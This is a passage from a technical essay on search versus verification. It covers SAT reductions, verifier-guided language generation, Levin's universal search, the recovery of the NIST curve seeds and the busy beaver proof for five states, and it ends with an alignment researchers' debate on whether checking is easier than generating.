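This takes n + 1 questions. It works because, if the first answer is yes, the partial assignment can always be completed. At each step some completion exists, and it makes the next variable either true or false, so if "true" can't be completed, "false" can. After n steps every variable has a value, so the assignment itself satisfies the formula.

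In the guest puzzle, the answers are yes, no, yes, no, yes. The first shows that a solution exists, and the other four give the solution: Ann no, Ben yes, Cora no, Dan yes. This procedure uses a filter that can only accept or reject to generate a solution. It is called a search-to-decision reduction because it turns the search into a series of yes/no decisions.

Ashby's advice to test the parts of an answer separately saves work in a similar way, but his parts don't affect one another. "Ann comes" breaks none of the six conditions by itself, and the contradiction appears only after three more steps of reasoning, so a filter that only looked for broken conditions would let it through. To reject it, the filter has to account for every possible way of completing the answer.

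That makes the filter at least as hard to build as a SAT solver, because its output for the empty beginning shows whether the formula is satisfiable. It is also no harder, because filling in the chosen values leaves a smaller SAT problem. After "Ann no, Ben yes", for example, the guest formula shrinks to d ∧ (¬c ∨ ¬d). A fast program for either task would therefore give a fast program for the other.

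The table shows what happens if the filter has no better method than to list the completions of each beginning.

| Variables | Queries to a filter for complete assignments | Queries to a filter for beginnings | Assignments tested inside the filter for beginnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | up to 16 | 5 | up to 31 |
| 20 | up to 1,048,576 | 21 | up to 2,097,151 |
| 100 | up to 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 101 | up to 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

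The solver makes only 21 queries for 20 variables, but in the worst case the filter does twice as much work as a plain search.

Checking the beginning of an answer saves work when the problem's structure makes beginnings easy to judge. For example, a string of brackets can still be balanced within a given length if each closing bracket matches the most recent unclosed one and there is room to close the rest.

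A filter for beginnings can be useful even if it sometimes errs, as long as a reliable check of the finished answer follows. Suppose a formula of 20 variables has one solution, and the filter gives one verdict per variable, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. All 20 verdicts are right in 36% of attempts. If the errors fall in different places each time, a solver who checks each result and restarts after a failure needs about three attempts on average. With 100 variables, the solver needs about 170 attempts, compared with about 10³⁰ possible assignments. With 1,000 variables, the solver needs about 2 × 10²² attempts, so longer answers need more accurate verdicts.

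### When the answer is no

If the host adds a seventh condition, that Ben and Dan do not both come, no guest list works. One proof is to show that each of the 16 lists fails, but with 100 variables such a proof would have about 10³⁰ entries. A shorter proof is that the first six conditions allow only the list with just Ben and Dan, and the seventh rules it out. Nobody knows whether every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof.

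A "no" answer to SAT is difficult to confirm because it means that every assignment fails, whereas one working assignment confirms a "yes". Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates make up the class co-NP. Wang and colleagues give its standard example, which is deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment. One failing assignment is enough to refute that, but confirming it may take far more. If P equals NP, this asymmetry disappears, because a fast solver could confirm a "no" by running again. A proof that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate of any kind would therefore prove that P and NP differ.

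The same problem arises for claims that a solution is the best possible. A delivery company can prove that a route of at most 700 kilometres exists by producing one. If it had a filter that could say whether any route of at most k kilometres exists, it could find the shortest length by repeatedly halving the range. Customers could then measure the route for themselves. But to know that nothing shorter exists they would have to trust the filter's last "no", for which there is no known short certificate in general. (For some questions, such as whether a program runs forever, no system of certificates covers every case, however long the certificates may be.)

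### Language models with a checker for unfinished text

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies both kinds of filter with a language model as the generator. The model receives the beginning of a text and produces a random next token. The task is to produce a text that meets some condition and has a probability above zero under the model. A process verifier accepts a beginning if some continuation of it meets the condition. The paper measures efficiency by the number of calls to the model.

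In the simplest case, the generator writes D random bits and the only acceptable string is D zeros. Checking only complete strings takes 2ᴰ attempts on average, at D generator calls each. Checking after every bit and redrawing the wrong ones takes an average of two calls per bit, or 2D in total. This saving is real because the verifier only has to detect a 1. For D = 20, the average falls from 20,971,520 generator calls to 40.

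A perfect process verifier makes the generator almost unnecessary, because someone could try every token at each position and keep one that passes. But for a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that could take five million checks, so a model that suggests likely tokens first still helps.

Botta and colleagues also prove that the task can be intractable without a process verifier. One of their theorems uses the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to select numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Checking a selection only requires adding up its numbers, but finding one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. A process verifier would reduce the number of calls to the model, but it would have to solve knapsack problems itself, and the number of calls doesn't include that work.

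Another of their theorems concerns missing information. The finished string of D bits must contain an even number of ones, but the model picks a last bit that makes the number odd unless the first D − 1 bits match a secret string. According to the theorem, finding a valid string takes at least 2ᴰ⁻¹ calls on average. (Someone who tries the possible secrets in random order will on average succeed halfway through, so half that figure seems right, but it is still exponential.) A process verifier, as they define it, would not help, because every beginning has some continuation with an even number of ones. To help, it would also need to know which strings the model can produce.

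Checking token by token can change how often each correct answer appears. Suppose the generator writes three random bits and the condition is that at least one is 0. Seven strings qualify. If the first two bits are both 1, the verifier forces the third to be 0, so 110 appears a quarter of the time and each of the other six an eighth of the time. This matters to someone who wants a representative sample, but not to someone who needs a single proof or program.

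For their experiments, Botta and colleagues trained verifiers that can make mistakes. When the verifier rejects the beginning of an answer, the program erases the last few tokens and replaces them with the model's most likely choices. They first tried this on a small model trained to write balanced strings of 32 round and square brackets. The verifier was a single layer of 1,024 parameters that read the model's internal state, and they trained and tested it on 882 labelled strings. On beginnings chosen because the model had gone wrong there, ordinary sampling completed 33% correctly, compared with 92% when the program could make up to four corrections of six tokens each. On 10,000 new beginnings of an unusual type, corrections of four tokens reduced the average number of errors from 462 to 200. Against a stronger baseline, which never picks very unlikely tokens, the reduction was smaller,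 from 240 to 179.

They then asked CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write test cases for a Python function that adds an item to a list. Of 800 requested cases, 66.0% were correct and distinct with the best ordinary sampling settings, and 71.4% with the trained verifier. The experiment had only five runs, and the standard error of the 66.0% figure was 4.2 points, so the difference could be chance. A verifier that gave random scores reached 66.3%. Replacing the trained verifier with an exact, rule-based one raised the result only to 71.9%. Botta and colleagues suspect that the limit by then was CodeLlama itself, which could make new mistakes each time it had to rewrite something.

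## Running every program: Levin's universal search and what prior knowledge saves

The searches described so far list answers, such as texts or guest lists. A search can instead list programs, run them all and check what each one prints. This helps when the answer is long but a short program can produce it. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 30 disks, the shortest solution has 1,073,741,823 moves. Nobody could find it by listing sequences of moves, but a program of a few lines can print it.

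Leonid Levin, who discovered NP-completeness independently of Stephen Cook, published a general method of this kind in 1973. Levin recalls that Kolmogorov found the idea too abstract and cared more about the paper's other results, but let him include it.

### Sharing out the time

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) introduces the method with two programs. If we don't know which is quicker, we can run both at half speed and stop when one succeeds. This takes at most twice as long as running the quicker program alone.

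There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all get equal shares of the time. Levin's search gives a program p that is l bits long a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time. These fractions add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. If you toss a fair coin for each bit, the sequence begins with p with probability 2⁻ˡ. It can't begin with two different programs, so these probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

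Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a version for a computer that runs one program at a time:

1. Set a budget of T = 2 steps.
2. Take each program of at most log₂ T bits, give it the puzzle as input, and run it for up to T × 2⁻ˡ steps, including the time to check its output.
3. If an output passes the check, print it and stop.
4. Otherwise, double T and go back to step 2.

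Suppose p solves the puzzle, and running it and checking its output together take t steps. It succeeds once T × 2⁻ˡ is at least t, so T must be at least 2ˡ × t. Because T doubles each round, the first T that is large enough is less than 2 × 2ˡ × t. That round takes at most T steps, and all the rounds up to and including it take fewer than 2T, so the whole search takes fewer than 4 × 2ˡ × t steps. (Chedid has a 2 in place of the 4, because he assumes that p uses up its last allowance exactly.) If all the programs could really run side by side, the bound would be 2ˡ × t.

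The bound holds for every program that solves the puzzle, so the program with the smallest 2ˡ × t gives the tightest bound, and nobody has to know in advance which program that is.

### Optimal up to a constant

For a whole family of puzzles, such as SAT, the factor 2ˡ depends on the program but not on the formula. As formulas get longer, the time for Levin's search therefore grows no faster than the time for the best program that finds solutions. If P equals NP, his search already finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time, even if nobody ever proves it. The search runs every program, including the 3-SAT algorithm that an OpenAI model found in October 2026, so it essentially had that algorithm's growth rate on satisfiable formulas decades before anyone knew the algorithm. On an unsatisfiable formula, Levin's search runs forever.

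Any cleverer search procedure is also a program on the list. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, uses this fact to compare two ways of dividing time among the programs. The cruder method gives half the steps to the first program, half the remaining steps to the second, and so on. It is at most a constant factor slower than the better method, because the better method is one of the programs it runs.

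In practice, the constant is what matters:

| Length of the program | Time to run it and check its output | Bound for Levin's search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | a microsecond | 1 second |
| 40 bits | a microsecond | 13 days |
| 60 bits | a microsecond | 36,500 years |
| 100 bits | a second | 10³⁰ seconds |

Forty bits is the length of five characters of ordinary text, and 10³⁰ seconds is more than a trillion times the age of the universe. Faster computers offer limited help. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber considers a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the maximum speed physics allows. Within a minute, it might find a 200-bit program that takes 10²⁰ steps to run. Finding a 300-bit program that takes the same number of steps would require about 10²⁹ seconds.

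Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so they probably have an efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. Such a method would need a very concise programming language, because every bit the language wastes doubles the search time. He says this is only a feeling, and leaves open whether some algorithm for an NP-complete search problem is so good that no other is ten times faster on infinitely many cases. Mathematicians start with years of training and other people's theorems, so their success is weak evidence about searches from scratch.

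### Counting time in bits

Description length ignores running time. Levin's alternative, written Kt, adds the two:

Kt(w) = the smallest value of l + log₂ t,

taken over all programs that print w, where l is the program's length and t is the time it needs. In a search, the programs also receive the puzzle, and t includes the check. Levin's search goes through possible answers in order of Kt and needs about 2ᵏ steps to cover all those with Kt up to k. So Kt is roughly the logarithm of the search time. Unlike description length, it is computable.

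A proof of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 100 symbols takes 6,644 bits to write out. A program that contains the proof is slightly longer than that and finishes almost at once. A program that lists all texts and checks each one may be only a few hundred bits long, but it can take 2⁶⁶⁴⁴ checks, which adds 6,644 bits for time. By this measure, brute force is no better than already having the proof. A 500-bit program that used some mathematical insight to find the proof in a billion steps would bring Kt down to about 530.

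Levin's search does not necessarily find the shortest proof first. A short proof can have a higher Kt than a long one if no short, fast program produces it.

### Why the checker must be fast and exact

Most programs on the list are unrelated to the puzzle. They print nonsense or never stop, so checking the output is the only way to know when the search has succeeded.

Checking time counts towards t, and the search multiplies it by 2ˡ. If the check takes a second instead of a microsecond, finding the 40-bit program takes up to 35,000 years instead of 13 days, even if the program itself finishes instantly. Hutter gives the example of multiplying two large tables of numbers, where he knew of no exact check that was faster than doing the multiplication again. (A randomised check is faster but can err.)

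Errors by the checker are just as damaging. There can be about a trillion programs of at most 40 bits, so even a checker that accepts only one wrong output in a million could pass a million of them. The search stops at the first output that passes, which would probably be a wrong answer from a short, quick program.

### Searching for proofs about programs

Hutter's own algorithm doesn't need to check answers. It starts from a slow program for the task, or just a formal specification, and does three things at once:

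1. With 10% of the time, it lists all proofs in a formal system. It keeps those which show that some program p always gives the correct result and finishes within a stated time bound.
2. With another 10%, it calculates these time bounds for the input at hand and notes which program has the lowest.
3. With the remaining 80%, it runs the program that currently has the lowest bound, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, until a program finishes.

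A proof-checking program takes the place of the answer checker. Once it has accepted a proof about p, every output of p is correct. Hutter shows that, for every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × (p's time bound) + d × (the time to calculate that bound) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on the input. For large inputs, the algorithm is usually only about five times slower than the fastest program that anyone could prove correct, and no one has to discover that program. If a proof exists for some far quicker way to multiply tables of numbers, Hutter's algorithm already multiplies large enough tables almost as quickly.

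The problem is c, which doubles with every bit in the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text, c is more than 10³⁰² steps. This constant is added to the running time, whereas Levin's multiplies it, but both are too large for the methods to be practical. The method also requires a precisely specified task, and Hutter says it doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems.

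Chedid proposes a simpler search through proofs. He calculates that it is slower than the best program only by a factor that grows with the square of the proof's length. But his algorithm spends a fraction 2⁻ᵐ of each round on a proof of m bits, so it needs at least 2ᵐ steps before it has written the proof out. His formula omits these steps, which would take up nearly all of the running time for any input a computer could handle.

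### Any probability will do

The bound on Levin's search doesn't depend on the particular shares 2⁻ˡ. Any shares P(p) that add up to at most 1 will do, and a program that takes time t(p) to run and check then succeeds after a total time of about

t(p) / P(p).

We can think of P as the searcher's prior belief about which programs are likely to work. Doubling the right program's share halves the search time, so each bit of good prior knowledge speeds up the search as much as a computer twice as fast would. If the 100-bit program that runs in one second has a share of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the search takes about 10³⁰ seconds. With 80 bits of prior knowledge, the program's share rises to 2⁻²⁰ and the search takes about 12 days.

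Since the shares can't add up to more than 1, giving some programs more time means giving others less. A searcher who gives the right program a share of zero will never find it.

Acquiring this knowledge takes work. Part of it comes from designing the programming language. Schmidhuber notes that in many languages the word "While" must be followed by an opening bracket, so a search that uses the grammar gives the bracket a probability of 1 and needs no bits to specify it. Other knowledge comes from earlier searches. Chedid describes a proposal by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of description length, to store solutions and let new programs refer to them. If a new program needs a 60-bit routine and 1,000 routines are stored, including that one, a reference to it takes about 10 bits. Saving 50 bits makes the search about 10¹⁵ times faster. A third source is training, as when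 people sample programs from a language model that has learned from human code. As with preparing a filter, the work of acquiring this knowledge can be spread over many problems.

### Learning from an easier puzzle

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, puts Solomonoff's idea into practice. It solves a series of tasks and stores each successful program permanently. On a new task, it uses half its time to try extending the latest successful program and the other half to try fresh programs, which can call, copy or edit the stored ones. A program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that come after it. If the earlier solutions are useless, the search takes about twice as long as it would if all the time went to fresh programs.

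In Schmidhuber's experiment, programs were built from a set of 73 instructions. An ordinary personal computer searched for a week for a program to solve the Towers of Hanoi, but didn't get beyond three disks. Schmidhuber then had it start with an easier task, writing n ones followed by n twos for every n up to 30. After about a third of a day, it found a recursive program that works for any n. It then turned to the Hanoi puzzle, and about four days after the start of the experiment it had solved every case up to 30 disks, having tested 94 billion beginnings of programs.

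The Hanoi program had ten instructions. The first three raised the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier solution, and the other seven solved the puzzle. Given the earlier solution, the whole program had a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹. Without it, the seven instructions that solved the puzzle had a probability of only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The easier task therefore supplied about 11 bits, and Schmidhuber estimates that this shortened the search from several years to a few days. Solving the easier task first clearly reduced the total search time.

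But he had also supplied a lot of knowledge himself. He picked a first task that teaches recursion, which the Hanoi puzzle needs, and wrote special instructions for moving a disk and for swapping the roles of the pegs. He also raised the probabilities of some instructions by hand, which backfired slightly because it made four of the seven essential instructions less likely. If all 73 instructions had been equally likely, the seven together would have had a probability of 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, twice their actual probability.

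If Schmidhuber had kept only the few instructions that the solution uses, the solution's probability would have been about 10⁻⁶, a gain of some 24 bits over equal probabilities for all 73 instructions. But only someone who already knew the solution could have chosen that smaller set.

### The seeds of the elliptic-curve standards

A search in October 2026 shows how much searching a good guess can save. In 2000, the US standards institute NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations that now help protect much web traffic. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, writes them as y² = x³ − 3x + b, where the two sides need only leave the same remainder when divided by a large prime. Nearly every b should be safe, but someone might in principle choose one that makes the encryption easy to break.

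Each b came from scrambling a 160-bit number called a seed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds and, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), did not explain them. Some people suspected it had tried seed after seed until one produced a curve with a weakness only the agency knew about.

The seeds were already public, so listing all 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds would have revealed nothing new. The program that had produced the published seeds was missing. Levin's search addresses this kind of problem, and running a proposed program and comparing its output with the published seed is an excellent check.

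Earlier searchers were misled by a clue. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who generated the seeds, remembered scrambling a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". They therefore tried sentences, and their P assigned almost no probability to other kinds of program. They would not have found the answer however many sentences they tried.

Antipov (2026), in *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ*, reports that an internal version of Anthropic's language model Claude solved the puzzle in under half an hour. The model considered what sort of code from the late 1990s might leave a trace in the numbers, and found a pattern in their bits. It used the pattern to reconstruct the internal state of a random number generator, then ran the generator backwards to its starting point, which was a date.

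Valsorda (2026) describes the method in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The NSA's program used the computer's clock time, in seconds since 1970, to start drand48, a standard random number generator. It tried each successive 20-byte block of output as a seed and rejected those that gave an unsuitable curve. For the widely used curve P-256, the program started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate.

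The table shows how far each guess narrows the possibilities. The last row allows 8,192 candidates per starting time because the highest position Valsorda lists for any published seed is 7,026.

| What the searcher assumes | Possible seeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2¹⁶⁰ |
| The seed came from drand48, in any of its internal states | at most 2⁴⁸ |
| The generator started from the clock in 1997 or 1998, and the seed was among the first 8,192 candidates | about 2³⁹ |

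At a billion bytes per second, one processor could generate everything in the last row in about three hours. Someone who had to try a thousand different generators and ways of using them would need about four months, since a thousand alternatives add only 10 bits. Cook remarks that the search took a lot of brute force, and that even thinking of possibilities to test was a sort of brute force at a higher level. Claude's half hour doesn't include its training, where it presumably learned how programmers in the 1990s generated random numbers.

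Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer in 2023, checked it by writing his own version of the procedure. A chance match is practically impossible, because a wrong procedure that could produce 2³⁹ different seeds would have about a 2⁻¹²¹ chance of matching all 160 bits of a given published seed. The procedure also reproduces ten published seeds from only six starting times between May 1997 and April 1998. Those seeds contain 1,600 bits, but a short program can generate them from the starting times and the seeds' positions in each run, which together take up fewer than 300 bits.

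We know from the match how the seeds arose, but not why the NSA chose these ones. For P-256, the 876th candidate also met every known condition, yet the standard uses the 1,842nd. About half of the suitable candidates are missing in this way, and nobody has found out why. Valsorda calculates that even if the agency could choose any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it, it had barely 30 bits of freedom. That would be enough to find a curve with a property that one in a billion curves has. The only detailed method of sabotage he mentions, which the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017, needs 70 bits.

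## The busy beaver: a complete list of small programs that took decades to check

Levin's search has to ration the time it gives each program, because some programs never stop and there is no general way to tell which. Solving the busy beaver problem for a given program size requires knowing which programs of that size never stop. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the problem in 1962 to give a simple example of a function that no program can compute.

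### Machines, halting and S(n)

A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer. It has a tape of cells, endless in both directions, with a 0 or a 1 in each cell, and a head positioned at one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of n states, called A, B, C and so on. For each state and each symbol under the head, a table specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one cell left or right, and which state to enter next. Table entries can be blank. The machine halts when it reaches a blank entry, and this counts as its last step. In the busy beaver problem, every machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros.

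Here is the full run of a two-state machine whose table has no rule for reading 1 in state B.

| Step | State | Symbol read | Action | Ones on the tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | writes 1, moves right, enters B | 1 |
| 2 | B | 0 | writes 1, moves left, enters A | 2 |
| 3 | A | 1 | writes 1, moves left, enters B | 2 |
| 4 | B | 0 | writes 1, moves left, enters A | 3 |
| 5 | A | 0 | writes 1, moves right, enters B | 4 |
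| 6 | B | 1 | halts | 4 |

S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes. Some two-state machines run forever, but those that halt take at most six steps, so S(2) = 6. The next values are S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107. In 1963 Radó considered the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a proof of the value of S(4) twenty years later.

A five-state machine has ten entries in its table. Each entry is either blank or one of 20 rules (two symbols, two directions, five states), so there are 21¹⁰ = 16,679,880,978,201 possible tables. Naming one of them takes 44 bits, less than the forgotten eight-character password. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock searched the list for about ten days and found a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The proof that no halting five-state machine runs longer came in 2024, and *Determination of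 the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

The 35-year gap arose because it is much easier to confirm that a machine halts than that it runs forever. We can confirm that the 1989 machine halts by running it for 47 million steps, which is easy for a modern computer. But a machine that is still running after a trillion steps might halt at the next one, so running it can never show that it won't halt.

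Anyone who knew S(5) in advance could have used it as a time limit, since any five-state machine still running after that many steps will run forever. The number takes only 26 bits to write. One processor running a billion steps a second would then have needed about ten weeks to check all the non-halting machines on the shortened list described below.

### Growing the list as a tree

Many of the 16.7 trillion tables describe machines that behave identically. To avoid the repeats, the proof uses a method that Brady devised in the 1960s, called tree normal form. It fills in a rule only when a machine needs one:

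1. Start with an empty table. This machine halts at once, because it has no rule for reading 0 in state A.
2. Make a copy of the machine for each way of filling in the missing rule.
3. Find out whether each copy halts. If it does, it has reached another missing rule, so go back to step 2. If it never halts, leave its other blanks alone, because it will never use them.

For example, the first rule might be to write 0, move right and stay in state A. The head then moves right forever and the machine uses no other rule, so one check settles all 21⁹ tables that begin this way, or about 794 billion. The method also counts machines as one if they differ only in the names of their states or are mirror images of each other. This leaves 181,385,789 machines, about one for every 92,000 tables.

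Step 3 depends on whether each machine halts, so nobody could complete the list, or even know its length, before determining which machines halt. In the earlier cases, the generator could finish its list without the filter.

### Partial deciders

Blanchard and colleagues call a program a decider if it takes a machine as input and always returns "halts", "never halts" or "unknown" after a finite time. It can return "unknown" for any machine, but its other answers must be correct. As a filter for machines that never halt, a decider has a false-positive rate of zero and a true-positive rate below 1.

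The simplest decider looks for loops. It runs a machine for a fixed number of steps and records the state, the symbol read and the head's position at each step. It then looks for a sequence of states and symbols that occurs twice in a row. If the head was on the same cell at the start of both occurrences, the machine will repeat the sequence forever. The machine will also run forever if, at both starts, the head was at the furthest point it had reached so far in the same direction, because it has only zeros ahead of it each time and so repeats the sequence further and further along the tape. With a limit of 130 steps, this decider settles 97% of the machines on the list.

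A second decider, called n-gram closed position set, tracks the head's surroundings instead of the whole tape. Suppose it looks at three cells on each side, and the machine is in state B reading a 0, with 011 to the left and 100 to the right. If the rule is to write 1, move right and enter state C, the machine will next read a 1, with 111 to the left and 00 followed by an unknown cell to the right. The decider fills in the unknown cell in every way that matches a group of three cells it has already recorded on that side. It adds each result to a collection and repeats the process until it finds nothing new. If nothing in the collection requires a missing rule, the machine never halts.

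The collection may contain surroundings that never occur in the actual run. If one of these calls for a missing rule, the decider returns "unknown". But the collection includes all the surroundings that do occur, so a verdict of "never halts" is always correct. Similar reasoning shows that a chess bishop on a white square will never reach a black one, however long the game goes on.

The proof applies its methods roughly in this order:

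| Method | Never halt | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| n-gram closed position set | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Repeated word list | 6,577 | 0 |
| Finite automata | 23 | 0 |
| Weighted finite automata | 17 | 0 |
| Running for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 |

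The first two deciders leave only 6,837 machines, including the 1989 champion. For 40 of these, the proof contains ready-made certificates, which are the finite automata in the table. Each automaton is a small abstract machine that separates the blank starting tape from every tape that leads to a halt. Checking a certificate takes little computing, but some took several weeks to find, essentially by brute force.

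### Thirteen stubborn machines

The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One, Skelet #1, eventually loops, but only after more than 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps, and each round of the loop takes 8,468,569,863 steps. Skelet #17 keeps a list of numbers on its tape and would halt if the first two were ever 0 while all the rest were even. This never happens, but proving it in a form that a computer could check took nearly 7,000 lines.

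Georgi Georgiev, a Bulgarian known online as Skelet, had picked out all thirteen in 2003. His program left 43 machines undecided, and he marked some others as easy to settle by hand, so he may well have been within a few dozen machines of the answer two decades early. But the program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal, and other people had no good way to check its millions of results.

Brady's proof for four states had a similar weakness. He examined long printouts of the last few machines until he had established "to the author's satisfaction" that none would ever stop.

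For five states, a contributor known only as mxdys wrote the whole argument in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof-checking system similar to Lean. mxdys drew on two years of work by the bbchallenge collaboration, an online group that Tristan Stérin founded in 2022 and whose members mostly have no academic post. The proof first shows that the listing method misses no machine that matters and that each decider is correct. Coq then runs the deciders on all 181,385,789 machines, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A sceptic has to trust Coq and read the 121 lines that define the problem and state the result. The same methods confirm that S(4) = 107.

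### Why no decider works for every machine

A perfect decider for five-state machines now exists: run the machine for 47,176,870 steps and see whether it has stopped. But no program can do this for machines of all sizes, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. Suppose that a program D always reports correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. Then someone could write a program E that works as follows:

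1. Take the text of any program p as input.
2. Use D to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
3. If D reports that p halts, loop forever. If D reports that p runs forever, halt.

When E runs on its own text, it loops forever if D reports that it halts, and halts if D reports that it runs forever. D is wrong either way, so no such program exists. The same limit applies to machines that start on blank tapes, because a machine can begin by writing whatever input it needs.

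This also means that no program can compute S(n) for every n. If one did, we could find out whether any n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps. But for any single machine, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" gives the right answer, though it can be hard to know which.

Whatever kind of certificate we choose, some machines that never halt don't have one. Suppose they all did, and that some program could check the certificates. We could then take any machine and alternate between running it for one more step and testing one more text as a possible certificate. Eventually the machine would halt or a certificate would turn up, so we could decide whether any given machine halts, which is impossible.

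Small machines can also encode famous problems. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that tests even numbers above 2 in turn and halts if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. A 748-state machine halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, if those axioms are consistent, they can't prove their own consistency, so they can't establish the value of S(748). A user of the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), reports that 230 states are enough for such a machine. Scott Aaronson conjectures that even the value of S(20) can't be proved from the axioms.

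### Six states and Antihydra

With six states there are 25¹² tables, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, and tree normal form cuts them to about 33 billion. BusyBeaverWiki, the collaboration's own reference site, recorded 1,458,704 undecided machines in May 2023, 1,416 in November 2025 and 608 on 30 October 2026. The latest figure leaves out machines whose fate follows from that of another machine on the list. Including them brings the total to 1,303, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*.

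AI has played a larger part here than it did for five states, especially with the last thousand machines. It has also helped with the related problem of machines with two states and five symbols. In October 2026 a contributor posted 22 proofs made with GPT-6 and another AI system, Aristotle, and by 3 November mxdys had confirmed them in Rocq.

Some six-state machines halt only after so many steps that nobody could confirm it by running them. The current champion, which mxdys found in June 2025, halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. That number is a tower of powers of 2 (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos. People know that the machine halts only because they have proved rules that replace enormous numbers of steps with one.

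The best-known undecided machine is Antihydra. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, mxdys reported its erratic behaviour on 28 June 2024, and another contributor, Racheline, soon found rules that describe it completely. They amount to a simple game with a number, which starts at 8, and a counter, which starts at 0:

1. If the number is even, add 2 to the counter.
2. If it is odd, subtract 1 from the counter. If the counter is already 0, halt.
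3. Multiply the number by 3/2, round down, and repeat.

The number starts at 8 and then becomes 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and 135. After each of these eight values, the counter is 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 10. Antihydra halts only if, at some point, the odd numbers in the sequence outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

This almost certainly never happens. If each number were even or odd at random, the counter would rise by half a unit per round on average, and the chance of its ever falling m below its current level would be about 0.618ᵐ. Blanchard and colleagues use this model to calculate the chance of a fall of more than a billion from the height the counter is known to reach, and get less than 1 in 10^224,394,394. But the numbers aren't random, since each one is determined by the one before. Blanchard and colleagues also note that bad models of this kind have predicted that a machine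 was certain to halt when a proof showed that it never does.

The busy beaver community calls a machine like this a cryptid, which BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* describes as a machine whose behaviour follows a fairly simple rule that leads to an unsolved and presumably hard mathematical problem. Antihydra's rule resembles the one in the Collatz problem, which is whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. John Conway proved in 1972 that no program can answer this sort of question for every rule in a general class of such rules. His result doesn't rule out a proof about Antihydra itself, but nobody can establish S(6) without settling whether that machine halts.

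Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, used Google's Gemini models to look for more such machines. Their system runs an undecided machine, looks for patterns on its tape, proposes exact rules for how they change, tests the rules and then proves them in Lean. It found rules for eleven six-state machines that nobody had documented before. Whether these machines halt is still unknown, but each case is now a question about arithmetic, which may or may not be easier to answer.

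Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5). Blanchard and colleagues now predict the same for S(6), and say they are keeping up the tradition.

### Is checking easier than generating?

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth used the halting problem to argue against the common view that checking an answer is easier than generating one. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts. People often base the common view on the belief that P differs from NP. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this belief doesn't show how often checking is easy in general.

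Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the view mostly comes from everyday work, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. He thought Wentworth's example depended on borderline cases. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and someone brings one that is 6.000001 inches tall, you would need very precise instruments to check it, but you can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and ask for something clearer.

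The five-state machines give some idea of what we lose under this policy. Suppose we accept a machine only if it halts within 130 steps. We keep 48,367,435 of the 48,379,894 machines that halt, so we lose almost nothing if any halting machine will do. But the 12,459 we reject include the champion, which is the machine we are looking for in the busy beaver problem. To prove that it is the champion, we also have to determine whether each of the other machines halts, so we can't replace Skelet #17 with a machine that is easier to check.

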